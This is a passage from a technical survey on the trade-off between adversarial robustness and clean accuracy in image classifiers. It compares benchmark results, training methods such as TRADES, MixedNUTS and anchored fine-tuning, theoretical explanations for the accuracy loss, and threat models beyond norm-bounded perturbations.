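The 75.28% is also higher than the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues' record network, perhaps because *VanillaBench* counts only AutoAttack scores and omits results from stronger attacks by outsiders.

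### Why the reference changes the answer

On ImageNet, the same 30 networks trail the best undefended network by 17.9 points and undefended networks of the same design by 8.5. The 8.5-point gap comes close to isolating the effect of adversarial training, so it is the relevant figure for someone thinking of adversarially training a network they already have. The 17.9-point gap is relevant to someone choosing among all available classifiers, but much of it has nothing to do with adversarial training, because the best ImageNet score, 91.0%, belongs to CoCa, a large model trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures. *VanillaBench* has a category for undefended networks trained without extra data, but its top scores are the same on every list, so that category evidently includes models like CoCa.

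The comparison by design is also imperfect, because 94 of its 184 matches use a proxy for a design whose undefended accuracy nobody had published. *VanillaBench* substitutes WideResNet-40-8 for WideResNet-70-16, which is common among robust networks. The substitute has fewer and narrower layers, so the comparison probably understates the loss. On the ℓ2 list, the substitution also makes the most robust network appear more accurate than its undefended counterpart, with 95.51% clean accuracy against 95.34%.

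On CIFAR-100, the proxies seem to overstate the gap instead. The most robust network has 75.13% clean accuracy and a stated gap of 20.21 points, which implies an undefended accuracy of 95.34%. But that is the CIFAR-10 score of WideResNet-40-8. The CIFAR-100 reference for the related WideResNet-28-10 is 80.75%, which would make the gap less than six points. The average of 14.0 points for exact matches is therefore more reliable than 17.5, although it covers only ten networks. The ImageNet figure of 8.5 points is the most reliable in the table, since all 30 matches are exact.

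Some figure captions also contradict the tables. According to one, no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but these networks average 87.5% in the tables. The same caption lists the undefended ImageNet reference at 93.58%, which is higher than the best score in the tables.

The networks date from 2018 to 2024 and improved a good deal over that time, which averages over all of them don't show. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust networks rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. The ten most robust networks on each list also lose less clean accuracy than the rest. They trail the best undefended network by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 13.1 on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100.

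### How the loss grows with the budget

The lists differ in data, design and budget, so they don't isolate the effect of each. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained the same 18-layer network, ResNet-18, against PGD at several ℓ∞ budgets. The table gives its clean accuracy.

| Training budget | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
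| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.1% | 75.4% | 60.4% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 69.8% | 60.2% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 66.1% | 58.2% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 61.1% | 55.4% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 55.6% | 51.5% |

Adversarial training at 8/255 lowered ordinary accuracy by 11.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 19.8 on CIFAR-100. The two datasets have the same number of images at the same size, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples and more classes resemble each other. The number of classes can't fully explain the larger loss, because the network lost only 8.9 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A wider network, WideResNet-28-10, lost somewhat less on CIFAR-10 (9.0 points) and CIFAR-100 (18.1) but more on Tiny-ImageNet (10.0).

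Training with a small perturbation budget can make a network much more robust with little loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, training at 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by two points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget from 27.8% to 83.7%. But the same network's accuracy was only 7.1% under attack at 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 reached 31.3% under that stronger attack, but only 74.3% at 1/255. Training for a stronger attack than the network will face therefore lowers accuracy on weakly attacked pictures as well as clean ones.

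### One network for several budgets

Hou and Liu tried to avoid this choice with a network that takes the expected budget as a second input. An add-on that increases the number of weights by 4.6% converts the budget into scaling factors and offsets for the network's internal signals. During training, the attack uses a randomly chosen budget, and the network receives the same number. After training, an operator can set this input to zero for ordinary use and raise it when attacks seem likely.

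With the setting at zero, the ResNet-18 version had 93.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, only 1.2 points below an ordinarily trained network. With the setting at 8/255, it had 87.4% clean accuracy and 45.2% accuracy under a PGD attack with that budget, compared with 84.1% and 43.1% for the network trained only for 8/255.

However, the operator has to match the setting to the strength of the attack, which attackers don't disclose. When the setting was zero and the attack used 8/255, accuracy under PGD fell to 11.7%. The advantage over specialised networks also disappears under stronger attacks. Hou and Liu write that their network matches or beats the specialised networks at every budget, but in their own AutoAttack results at 8/255 it scored lower, with 25.3% versus 31.3% for ResNet-18 and 24.5% versus 37.5% for WideResNet-28-10. Even the specialised networks were weak by the usual standards.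 In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 against PGD at the same budget and got 46.7% under AutoAttack, with 82.9% clean accuracy.

### Keeping within a fixed loss

Someone who runs a system may be able to say in advance how much accuracy loss is acceptable. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) set such a limit in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* for software that works out where a camera is, which robots and self-driving cars use to get a rough position. The software turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a descriptor, and finds the nearest descriptor among stored pictures whose locations are known. Its accuracy is the share of pictures for which the top match shows the right place.

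Kira and colleagues took two released models, SuperVLAD and BoQ, and attacked only the camera image. At a budget of 1/255, accuracy fell to at most 0.2% on all four test collections. They then fine-tuned both models adversarially and checked every three epochs whether clean accuracy on a validation set had dropped by more than five points. With plain adversarial training, both models exceeded that limit at every check. By the first check, SuperVLAD had lost 9.5 points and BoQ 6.9.

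Their modified method adds an "anchor" to the loss, which penalises the distance between the new model's descriptor of the attacked picture and the original model's descriptor of the clean one. This keeps the descriptors close to where they were. Plain training can rearrange them all, because it only requires the attacked picture to end up nearer to the right place than to wrong ones. Kira and colleagues also changed the ranking part of the loss, but without the anchor, no version of their method came within five points either.

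| Results on the validation set | Clean accuracy lost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD, with anchor | 4.6 points | 47.3% |
| BoQ, with anchor | 4.7 points | 55.3% |
| SuperVLAD, plain training at its most robust | over 14 points | 56.1% |
| BoQ, plain training at its most robust | 13 points or more | 58.3% |

Accuracy under attack here is the average of the results at 2/255 and 4/255.

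The five-point limit didn't hold on the test collections. The anchored models lost 12.3 and 13.6 points on average. They lost 1.6 and 2.5 points on Pitts30k, but between 17 and 24 on the two collections with large changes of season or lighting. SuperVLAD had already lost 6.5 points on one of these after fine-tuning without any attacks, so training against attacks doesn't account for all of the loss. Plain adversarial training did worse, with losses of up to 41 points. An organisation that measures the loss on familiar pictures may therefore badly underestimate it for the conditions in which its system will be used.

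The anchor also somewhat reduces protection against stronger attacks. On the test collections at 2/255, the two methods were about equally robust, and the anchored models had about ten points more clean accuracy. At 4/255, plain training was more robust by 9.2 points on SuperVLAD and 5.6 on BoQ.

### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

Another approach leaves both networks as they are and combines their answers. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, run each picture through an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one, then mix the class probabilities:

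p = (1 − α) · p_ordinary + α · p_robust

The ordinary classifier always puts 100% on its chosen class. The robust one can override that choice only if its top class leads the next by more than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.67 when α = 0.6. Suppose an attack makes the ordinary classifier label a cat as a dog, while the robust classifier gives cat 90% and dog 10%. The mixture gives cat 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and dog 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, so the answer is cat. On a clean picture of a dog, the robust classifier might wrongly favour cat by 55% to 45%. That lead is too small, so the mixture keeps the ordinary classifier's correct answer.

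This works because adversarially trained classifiers tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Bai and colleagues strengthen this tendency with a formula that makes large confidence margins larger and small ones smaller. The formula has only three adjustable numbers. Running an attack on 1,000 pictures takes one to three hours on a GPU, and finding good values for the three numbers and α then takes seconds on a laptop.

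| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Billion operations per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 98.5% | 0% | 30 |
| | Robust | 93.3% | 71.1% | 121 |
| | Mixed | 95.2% | 69.7% | 151 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 91.4% | 0% | 30 |
| | Robust | 75.2% | 42.7% | 78 |
| | Mixed | 83.1% | 41.8% | 108 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 86.2% | 0% | 69 |
| | Robust | 78.9% | 59.6% | 68 |
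| | Mixed | 81.5% | 58.5% | 137 |

The mixture recovers between a third and a half of the lost clean accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy. It also has to run both networks on every image, which adds 25% to the computation on CIFAR-10 and doubles it on ImageNet.

The ordinary classifier's all-or-nothing vote hides the gradient, so Bai and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to follow the gradient of a smooth stand-in for the mixture. On CIFAR-100, the adapted attack left 41.8% accuracy, compared with 43.0% for an attack that had to go through their formula directly. The gradient-free part of the adapted attack found no further errors, which suggests that hidden gradients don't explain the result.

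### Small gains from changing the training

Researchers have also spent years looking for a training method that loses less accuracy. Wang, Ye and colleagues found that weakening the attack on training pictures near the decision boundary barely changed the network's robustness but could raise its clean accuracy. Their method does this and adds a loss term that makes the network's answers change more smoothly between altered versions of a picture. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.9% to 83.7% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.9%.

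They also built a version on top of a stronger existing method and compared it with eleven other methods. It reached 82.8% clean and 51.7% robust accuracy, an average of 67.2%, compared with 66.7% for adversarial training with averaged weights, a technique from 2018. The method with the highest clean accuracy, 85.5%, had only 37.2% robust accuracy. With networks of this size and no extra data, most changes to the training have either raised one kind of accuracy while lowering the other or improved both only slightly.

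### Some classes lose much more than others

Average accuracy also hides large differences between classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has equally many pictures of each class:

| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
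| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |

Clean accuracy fell by 23.5 points for cats but only 2.9 for ships. The classes that lost the most clean accuracy also gained the least accuracy under attack. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) likewise found that adversarial training widens the accuracy gaps between classes on balanced data.

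Xu and colleagues showed mathematically how this can happen even when average accuracy hardly changes. In a one-dimensional version of their argument, a tight class is centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and a spread-out class on +2 with a standard deviation of 2. The best single boundary is at −0.34 and misclassifies 4.8% of the tight class and 12.1% of the spread-out class. If an attacker can move every point by up to 1 towards the boundary, the best boundary shifts to +0.24, closer to the centre of the spread-out class. On unaltered points, the error rate then falls to 1.3% for the tight class and rises to 18.9% for the spread-out class.

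A traffic-sign reader could therefore have a good average and still be unreliable on a few signs. Researchers have tried giving difficult classes more weight during training, or varying the strength of the training attacks by class. *GF-Score* (2026) notes that these methods change training but don't help check a finished network, and proposes a way to measure differences between classes without retraining or attacks.

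### When robust training helps on new tasks

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) adapted ImageNet classifiers to twelve other image datasets. The adversarially trained classifiers often did better on the new task than ordinary ones, despite lower accuracy on ImageNet. This held whether the researchers retrained only the final layer or the whole network, although the best perturbation size for adversarial training varied from task to task.

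The place-recognition results seem to show the opposite, since the robust models lost the most accuracy on the least familiar pictures. But Kira and colleagues tested their models on new places and seasons without retraining them, whereas Salman and colleagues trained theirs on examples from each new task. The benefit may depend on having such examples.

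## Why does robustness cost accuracy, and must it?

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures than ordinary networks do, and researchers disagree about why. If accuracy and robustness conflict in the data, no training method can deliver both. If the drop in accuracy comes from too few training pictures or weak training methods, it should shrink with more pictures and better methods. The alterations usually allowed in training may also be too large, so that networks are trained to give the same answer for pictures that show different things.

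### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known case for an inherent conflict. It uses a simple problem in which every input has a label of +1 or −1 and consists of one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with probability p and is otherwise its opposite. Each weak feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean η when the label is +1 or −η when it is −1.

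Suppose p is 0.95, d is 100 and η is 0.3. A single weak feature has the right sign 62% of the time. But the average of all 100 has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its mean of 0.3 lies three standard deviations from zero, and its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time. If an attacker can shift every feature by 2η, or 0.6, the mean moves from 0.3 to −0.3 and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.6 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

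With more weak features, a much smaller attack is enough. If d is 10,000, an η of 0.03 gives the same clean accuracy, and a shift of 0.06 reverses it.

Combining the features more cleverly doesn't help. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

p/(1 − p) · δ

For p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%. Suppose 950 of 1,000 inputs have a correct strong feature and 50 have a wrong one. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 10 mistakes, so it must get at least 40 of the 50 right, which requires following the weak features at least 80% of the time when the two kinds disagree. If an attacker reverses the weak features of the other 950 inputs, those inputs look exactly like ones with a wrong strong feature. The classifier therefore follows the weak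 features at least 80% of the time and gets at most 190 right. On the remaining 50, both kinds of feature point to the wrong label after the attack.

More training data can't remove this conflict, because even the best possible classifier for clean inputs is fragile.

Handwritten digits behave somewhat like this model. When Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens, the ordinary one used even pixels only weakly related to the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored them. A classifier that saw only the more informative pixels was robust without adversarial training. Giving it more pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness.

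Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for useful but fragile features in photographs. They altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network mistook it for another class, then gave it that class's label. Most of the labels now looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained only on these pictures still classified unaltered test pictures far better than chance. It could have learned this only from the small alterations, so they must contain patterns that help distinguish the classes, even though people don't notice them. A network that has to ignore such patterns may lose some accuracy.

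This experiment shows that networks use fragile patterns, but it doesn't show that they have to. More robust patterns might carry the same information but be harder to learn.

### Robustness needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a problem in which a classifier can be both accurate and robust, but robustness takes more training examples. Each class is a cloud of points around a centre in d dimensions. One example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, while a robust one needs a number that grows roughly with √d.

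In the same setting, suppose each input has 10,000 numbers. At the centre of one class every number is 1 or −1, and at the centre of the other every sign is reversed. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 is added to each number. A learner with a single example has to use it as an estimate of the centre. That estimate is mostly noise, but its errors point in random directions and largely cancel when the classifier adds up all 10,000 numbers. The classifier is therefore right on more than 99.9% of new inputs. An attacker who can shift each number by 0.5 chooses the shifts so that the errors add up instead of cancelling, and the classifier then gets almost every input wrong. If the learner averages ten examples, robust accuracy is over 99%.

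The extra examples don't always need labels. *Robust Alignment*, by Wang and colleagues, proved that in the same mathematical model, a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √d can close the gap.

### How correct examples can do harm

A shortage of data explains low robustness more easily than it explains lower clean accuracy, because the altered training pictures have correct labels and might be expected to improve clean accuracy, or at least not reduce it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed how these pictures can reduce clean accuracy even when one classifier could be accurate on both clean and altered pictures.

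In a numerical version of their example, each input consists of three numbers a, b and c, and the true answer is a + c. The learner gives each number a weight and chooses the smallest weights that fit its examples. Its only example is (0, 0, 1), with the answer 1, so it chooses weights of 0, 0 and 1. Its training data then gains an altered version, (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The weight on a is now closer to its true value of 1, but the weight on b is further from its true value of 0. If b varies much more than a in new inputs, say with a variance of 9 against 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.5.

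The true rule fits both examples perfectly, but the learner has too few examples to find it. With enough examples to determine all the weights, the extra error disappears. Adversarial training may similarly force a neural network to fit many details around each training picture at the expense of the broader pattern.

### Does an accurate and robust classifier exist?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether pictures of different classes are close enough together to force a conflict. The ℓ∞ balls around two pictures can overlap only if the pictures are at most 2ε apart. In four collections, the closest pair of training pictures from different classes was much further apart than that:

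| Collection | Budget ε | Smallest distance between classes | Distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the figures leave out a handful of very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels.

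Yang and colleagues then proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to all changes smaller than r. This classifier assigns a picture to the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves a picture of a dog by less than r, it is still less than r from a picture of a dog and more than r from any picture in another class.

They conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the two classes overlap, and their proof holds only if the budget is at least as large as the distance between the centres of the weak features. Real budgets are well below the distances in the table. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that even where a perfect classifier exists, current networks may get their accuracy from fragile features and would lose some accuracy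 when trained to ignore them.

The existence proof also assumes that someone knows every possible picture of a dog, but CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training pictures of each class. With these alone, the classifier would match each new picture to the most similar training picture, and similarity between pixels is a poor guide to what a picture shows. The separation is also less impressive than it looks, because an ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 means only that at least one of 3,072 colour values differs by 54 steps out of 255. Almost any two photographs differ by at least that much in some value.

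To show that real networks could represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues trained a network with access to the test pictures and their labels. On CIFAR-10, it classified 100.00% of these pictures correctly when they were clean and 99.99% when they were attacked. Because training included the test data, this shows only that the network was large enough to represent such a classifier, not that it could learn one from the training pictures alone.

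*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems that shows the difference between a robust classifier existing and being learnable. Each problem has a perfectly robust classifier, and a simple algorithm can learn a perfectly accurate one, but this doesn't imply that anyone can learn a classifier with both properties. Suppose one very faint value in every picture always reveals the label, while the rest of the picture encodes it in an arbitrary way. A learner can quickly become accurate by using the faint value, but an attacker can easily overwrite it. A robust classifier would have to use the code instead, and learning that might take far more examples than anyone has.

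### Poor methods or too little data?

Yang and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on current training methods, partly because robust networks do much worse on new pictures than on their training pictures. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training pictures and about 93% of attacked ones, but only 83.5% of clean test pictures and 43.5% of attacked ones. Its clean accuracy fell by 16 points between training and test pictures, compared with 6 points for an ordinary network.

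They tried to reduce this gap with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. For their best robust network, accuracy under attack rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, but clean accuracy only from 84.5% to 84.7%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary training. Too little data could also explain the poor results on new pictures, so these experiments can't separate the two explanations.

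There is better evidence that current methods lose some accuracy unnecessarily. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues raised clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness by weakening the training attack on pictures near the decision boundary. When they weakened it on the other pictures instead, the network became much less robust. Using the full-strength attack on pictures near the boundary therefore seems to lower accuracy while adding almost no robustness, although the improvement in accuracy from weakening it was small.

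### When the ball is too large

Robustness and accuracy must conflict if the ball around a picture contains pictures that should have a different label. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches between negative and positive at every step of length ε. A classifier that follows the switches makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but an attacker with budget ε can fool it every time. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, and no classifier has a lower error rate under attack.

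When Tsipras and colleagues attacked robust CIFAR-10 networks with large changes, up to 0.125 or about 32 steps out of 255, the altered photographs often looked like another class. They note that training against such a strong attacker would be impossible.

Human tests by Bartoldson and colleagues showed that even at the usual 8/255, some attacked pictures no longer fit their labels. This is compatible with the distances Yang and colleagues measured, which are only between pictures in the dataset. The dataset may have no dog picture close to a particular horse picture, but the ball around the horse picture can still contain an altered version that looks like a dog.

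Perturbation balls that are too large probably aren't the main cause of the accuracy loss. The CIFAR-10 network that Hou and Liu trained at a radius of 1/255 had already lost two points of clean accuracy, and changing each colour value by one step is very unlikely to change an image's true class.

### Turning the trade-off into a dial

Zhang and colleagues also split robust error into two parts:

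robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean pictures the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary. In the earlier example with ten pictures, these were 10% and 30%, which add up to a robust error of 40%.

Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

L( f(x), y ) + (1/λ) · max L( f(x), f(x′) )

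The first term compares the network's answer on the clean picture x with the correct label y. The second compares its answers on the clean picture and on the most damaging altered version x′ in the ball. It doesn't involve the label, so the network can also learn from unlabelled pictures. A larger 1/λ puts more weight on keeping the answer stable. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with different settings:

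| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the parameter from 0.1 to 1 adds about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, but raising it from 1 to 5 adds only about one. On MNIST, the same parameter has little effect on clean accuracy, which falls from 99.4% to 99.2% while robust accuracy rises from 91.1% to 95.7%.

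An adjustable setting like this is useful whatever causes the trade-off, but it doesn't show that the trade-off is inevitable. If the classes are well separated, a perfect classifier has zero error of both kinds. The table shows only what one method can achieve with one network and 50,000 training images.

### Exponential misalignment

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed a geometric explanation for adversarial examples. They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class as all the pictures that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. The manifold for "cat" includes many pictures that no person would call a cat.

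To sample the manifold, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was at least 90% confident that it saw a cat. After collecting many such pictures, they estimated the number of independent directions in which these vary, using the *participation ratio*:

(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

If the pictures vary equally in three directions and not at all in any other, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. If the three variances are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is only 1.4, because most of the variance is in one direction.

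Real CIFAR-10 pictures of one class had a ratio of about 10, while an ordinary network's manifold had a ratio of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. On ImageNet the ratio was about 20 for real pictures and over 130,000 for the network. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 for real CIFAR-10 pictures and at least 500 for the network. The mismatch is called "exponential misalignment" because the number of distinct pictures in a set grows exponentially with the set's dimension. With ten possible values along each dimension, 10 dimensions allow 10¹⁰ combinations and 3,060 allow 10³⁰⁶⁰.

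A set that extends in almost every direction is close to almost every picture. In a simplified model, Salvatore and colleagues treat the manifold as an ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions. Each direction in which it doesn't extend adds 1/6 on average to the squared distance from a random picture, for a total of (D − d)/6. With D = 3,072, this is about 510 for an ellipsoid of 10 dimensions, but only 2 for one of 3,060. A second term depends on the ellipsoid's width. If a network's "cat" manifold is this close to almost every picture, a small change can make the network label almost any picture a "cat".

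They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to over 70%. The more robust networks had manifolds that were lower in dimension and further from random pictures. Even the most robust had a participation ratio of about 250, still far above 10. Most samples looked like noise to a person, but a network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable deer, dogs and horses, which were its classes with the lowest dimensions, between 80 and 140.

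The correlation is clear, but the measurements leave some doubt about what causes what. An ordinary network needs only a tiny change to the starting noise to become 90% confident, so the samples are still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. Their high dimension may largely be another measure of the network's fragility, not an explanation for it. The 90% threshold also makes the comparison uneven, because robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident about real pictures that they classify correctly, while ordinary ones are often more than 95% confident. A better test would be to train a network specifically for a low-dimensional manifold and see whether it becomes robust.

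Salvatore and colleagues offer only indirect evidence on the dispute, because they weren't trying to explain the loss of clean accuracy. They object to Ilyas and colleagues' account on the grounds that fragile features alone wouldn't explain why the whole manifold shrinks in robust networks. Their own account is more consistent with a shortage of data. Real pictures vary in few directions, so a network learns little from ordinary training about the rest of the space, where an attacker can search. They suggest that generated training pictures help by bringing the network's manifolds closer to the real data. Nothing in this account requires a robust network to be less accurate, and people seem to be both robust and accurate.

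### What extra data does to the gap

Training on more images is the most direct way to test between these explanations. The gap in clean accuracy should shrink if the problem is a shortage of examples, but remain however many images are added if the conflict is inherent.

Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as they increased the number of labelled training pictures. They then added 500,000 unlabelled pictures, ten times as many as in the original training set. They used *robust self-training*, in which an ordinary network first labels the new pictures and a second network then trains adversarially on both sets. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under attack at 8/255.

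| Training method | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 / 0.8 | 96.4 / 0.3 |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3 / 45.8 | 91.8 / 58.5 |
| TRADES | 84.0 / 55.4 | 89.7 / 63.1 |

The extra pictures also help the ordinary network, so the fair comparison is between networks in the same column. The gap between ordinary and PGD training fell from 7.9 points to 4.6, while robust accuracy rose by nearly 13 points. For TRADES, the gap fell from 11.2 points to 6.7. This is strong evidence that a shortage of data causes much of the lost accuracy.

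The extra unlabelled pictures didn't help clean accuracy by themselves. An earlier approach used the same pictures only to make the network's answers stable, without also teaching it the ordinary network's labels. It reached 56.5% accuracy under attack but only 83.2% clean accuracy.

Robustness to some kinds of change does not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to resist rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, accuracy under attack rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. A rotated cat is still plainly a cat, and learning this seems to help networks classify ordinary pictures.

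Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training pictures, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. This seems to conflict with the shrinking gap, but a mathematical model by Min and colleagues (2020), whose work Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, may reconcile the two. In the model, the gap at small budgets first grows with more data, then shrinks and finally disappears. At budgets large enough to change the correct answer, the gap remains even with unlimited data. Min and colleagues tested these predictions only in simulations. The 4.6 points that remain on CIFAR-10 could still come from too little data, fragile features or balls that are too large.

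## What happens when an attack falls outside the threat model a defence was built for?

A network that resists every change inside one ball may still fail against a slightly larger change or one of a different kind. Researchers settled on ℓp balls largely because they are convenient. One norm and one number define the rules in full. PGD can search a ball efficiently, since moving a picture back inside takes only a simple calculation. Laboratories that use the same norm and budget can compare their results directly, and a proof requires an exactly defined set. By 2018, well over fifty papers on defences followed nearly the same rules, according to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018).

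### What a ball leaves out

A picture shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same to a person. But if it contains a sharp vertical edge between black and white, the pixels along that edge turn from black to white or the reverse. Their colour values change by 255 steps out of 255, about 32 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8. If the edge runs the full height of a CIFAR-10 picture, 96 colour values change by this much. With values scaled from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 length of the change is then 9.8, about twenty times the usual budget of 0.5.

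Enlarging the ball doesn't help, because an ℓ∞ ball that includes this shift has a budget of 255/255 and so contains every possible picture. Distance in pixel values is a poor measure of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues reprint a set of pictures that are all the same ℓ2 distance from one original, although some look far more different from it than others. Even at the usual budget of 8/255, some attacked pictures no longer fit their labels. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise argues that norm-bounded changes can't represent the realistic ways pictures vary.

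### What attackers need to preserve

Gilmer and colleagues also asked which limits would apply to someone attacking a real product. They sorted attacks by what the attacker has to preserve:

| What the attacker has to preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |
| A message or function | Sending spam, or hiding malware from a detector |
| An unsuspicious appearance | A banned person walking past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
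| The content of a particular picture or video | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Every visible detail | No convincing example found |

The last row comes closest to the ℓp setting. In the other cases, the attacker can make changes that anyone would notice. People watching a pirated boxing match will put up with a cropped picture. A spammer can draw an image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

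Papers on defences often mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. A car has to cope with missing signs anyway. They doubt that making a sign reader resist invisible changes would be an improvement if it then made more mistakes on ordinary signs.

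They describe their scenarios as sketches, and a subtle attack does have some advantages, such as taking longer to detect. But they argue that attackers can use a more obvious change when a subtle one fails. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* and found that research also often assumes more access than outside attackers have.

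### Larger budgets and other norms

The mildest departure from the threat model is an attack that exceeds the perturbation budget. A small excess does limited damage. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, kept 36.6% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 43.1% for the network trained at 8/255. A larger excess does more damage, and their network trained at 1/255 lost most of its robustness at 8/255.

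Changing the norm can do as much damage. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) used an ℓ1 budget of 2,000 colour steps per CIFAR-10 picture, enough to switch almost eight values from 0 to 255. Their ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows over 12,000 steps in total, but at most four for any one value. They also tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels. The table gives accuracy under each attack. Figures marked "about" follow from the averages in the paper.

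| Network trained against | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | Rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 5.9% |
| ℓ∞ | 71.0% | about 19% | about 9% |
| ℓ1 | 53.4% | 66.2% | – |
| Rotations and shifts | 0% | – | about 83% |

ℓ1 training carried over to ℓ∞ attacks much better than the reverse. Training against ℓ∞ gave almost no protection against rotations, and training against rotations gave none against ℓ∞.

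### Attacks that nobody trained for

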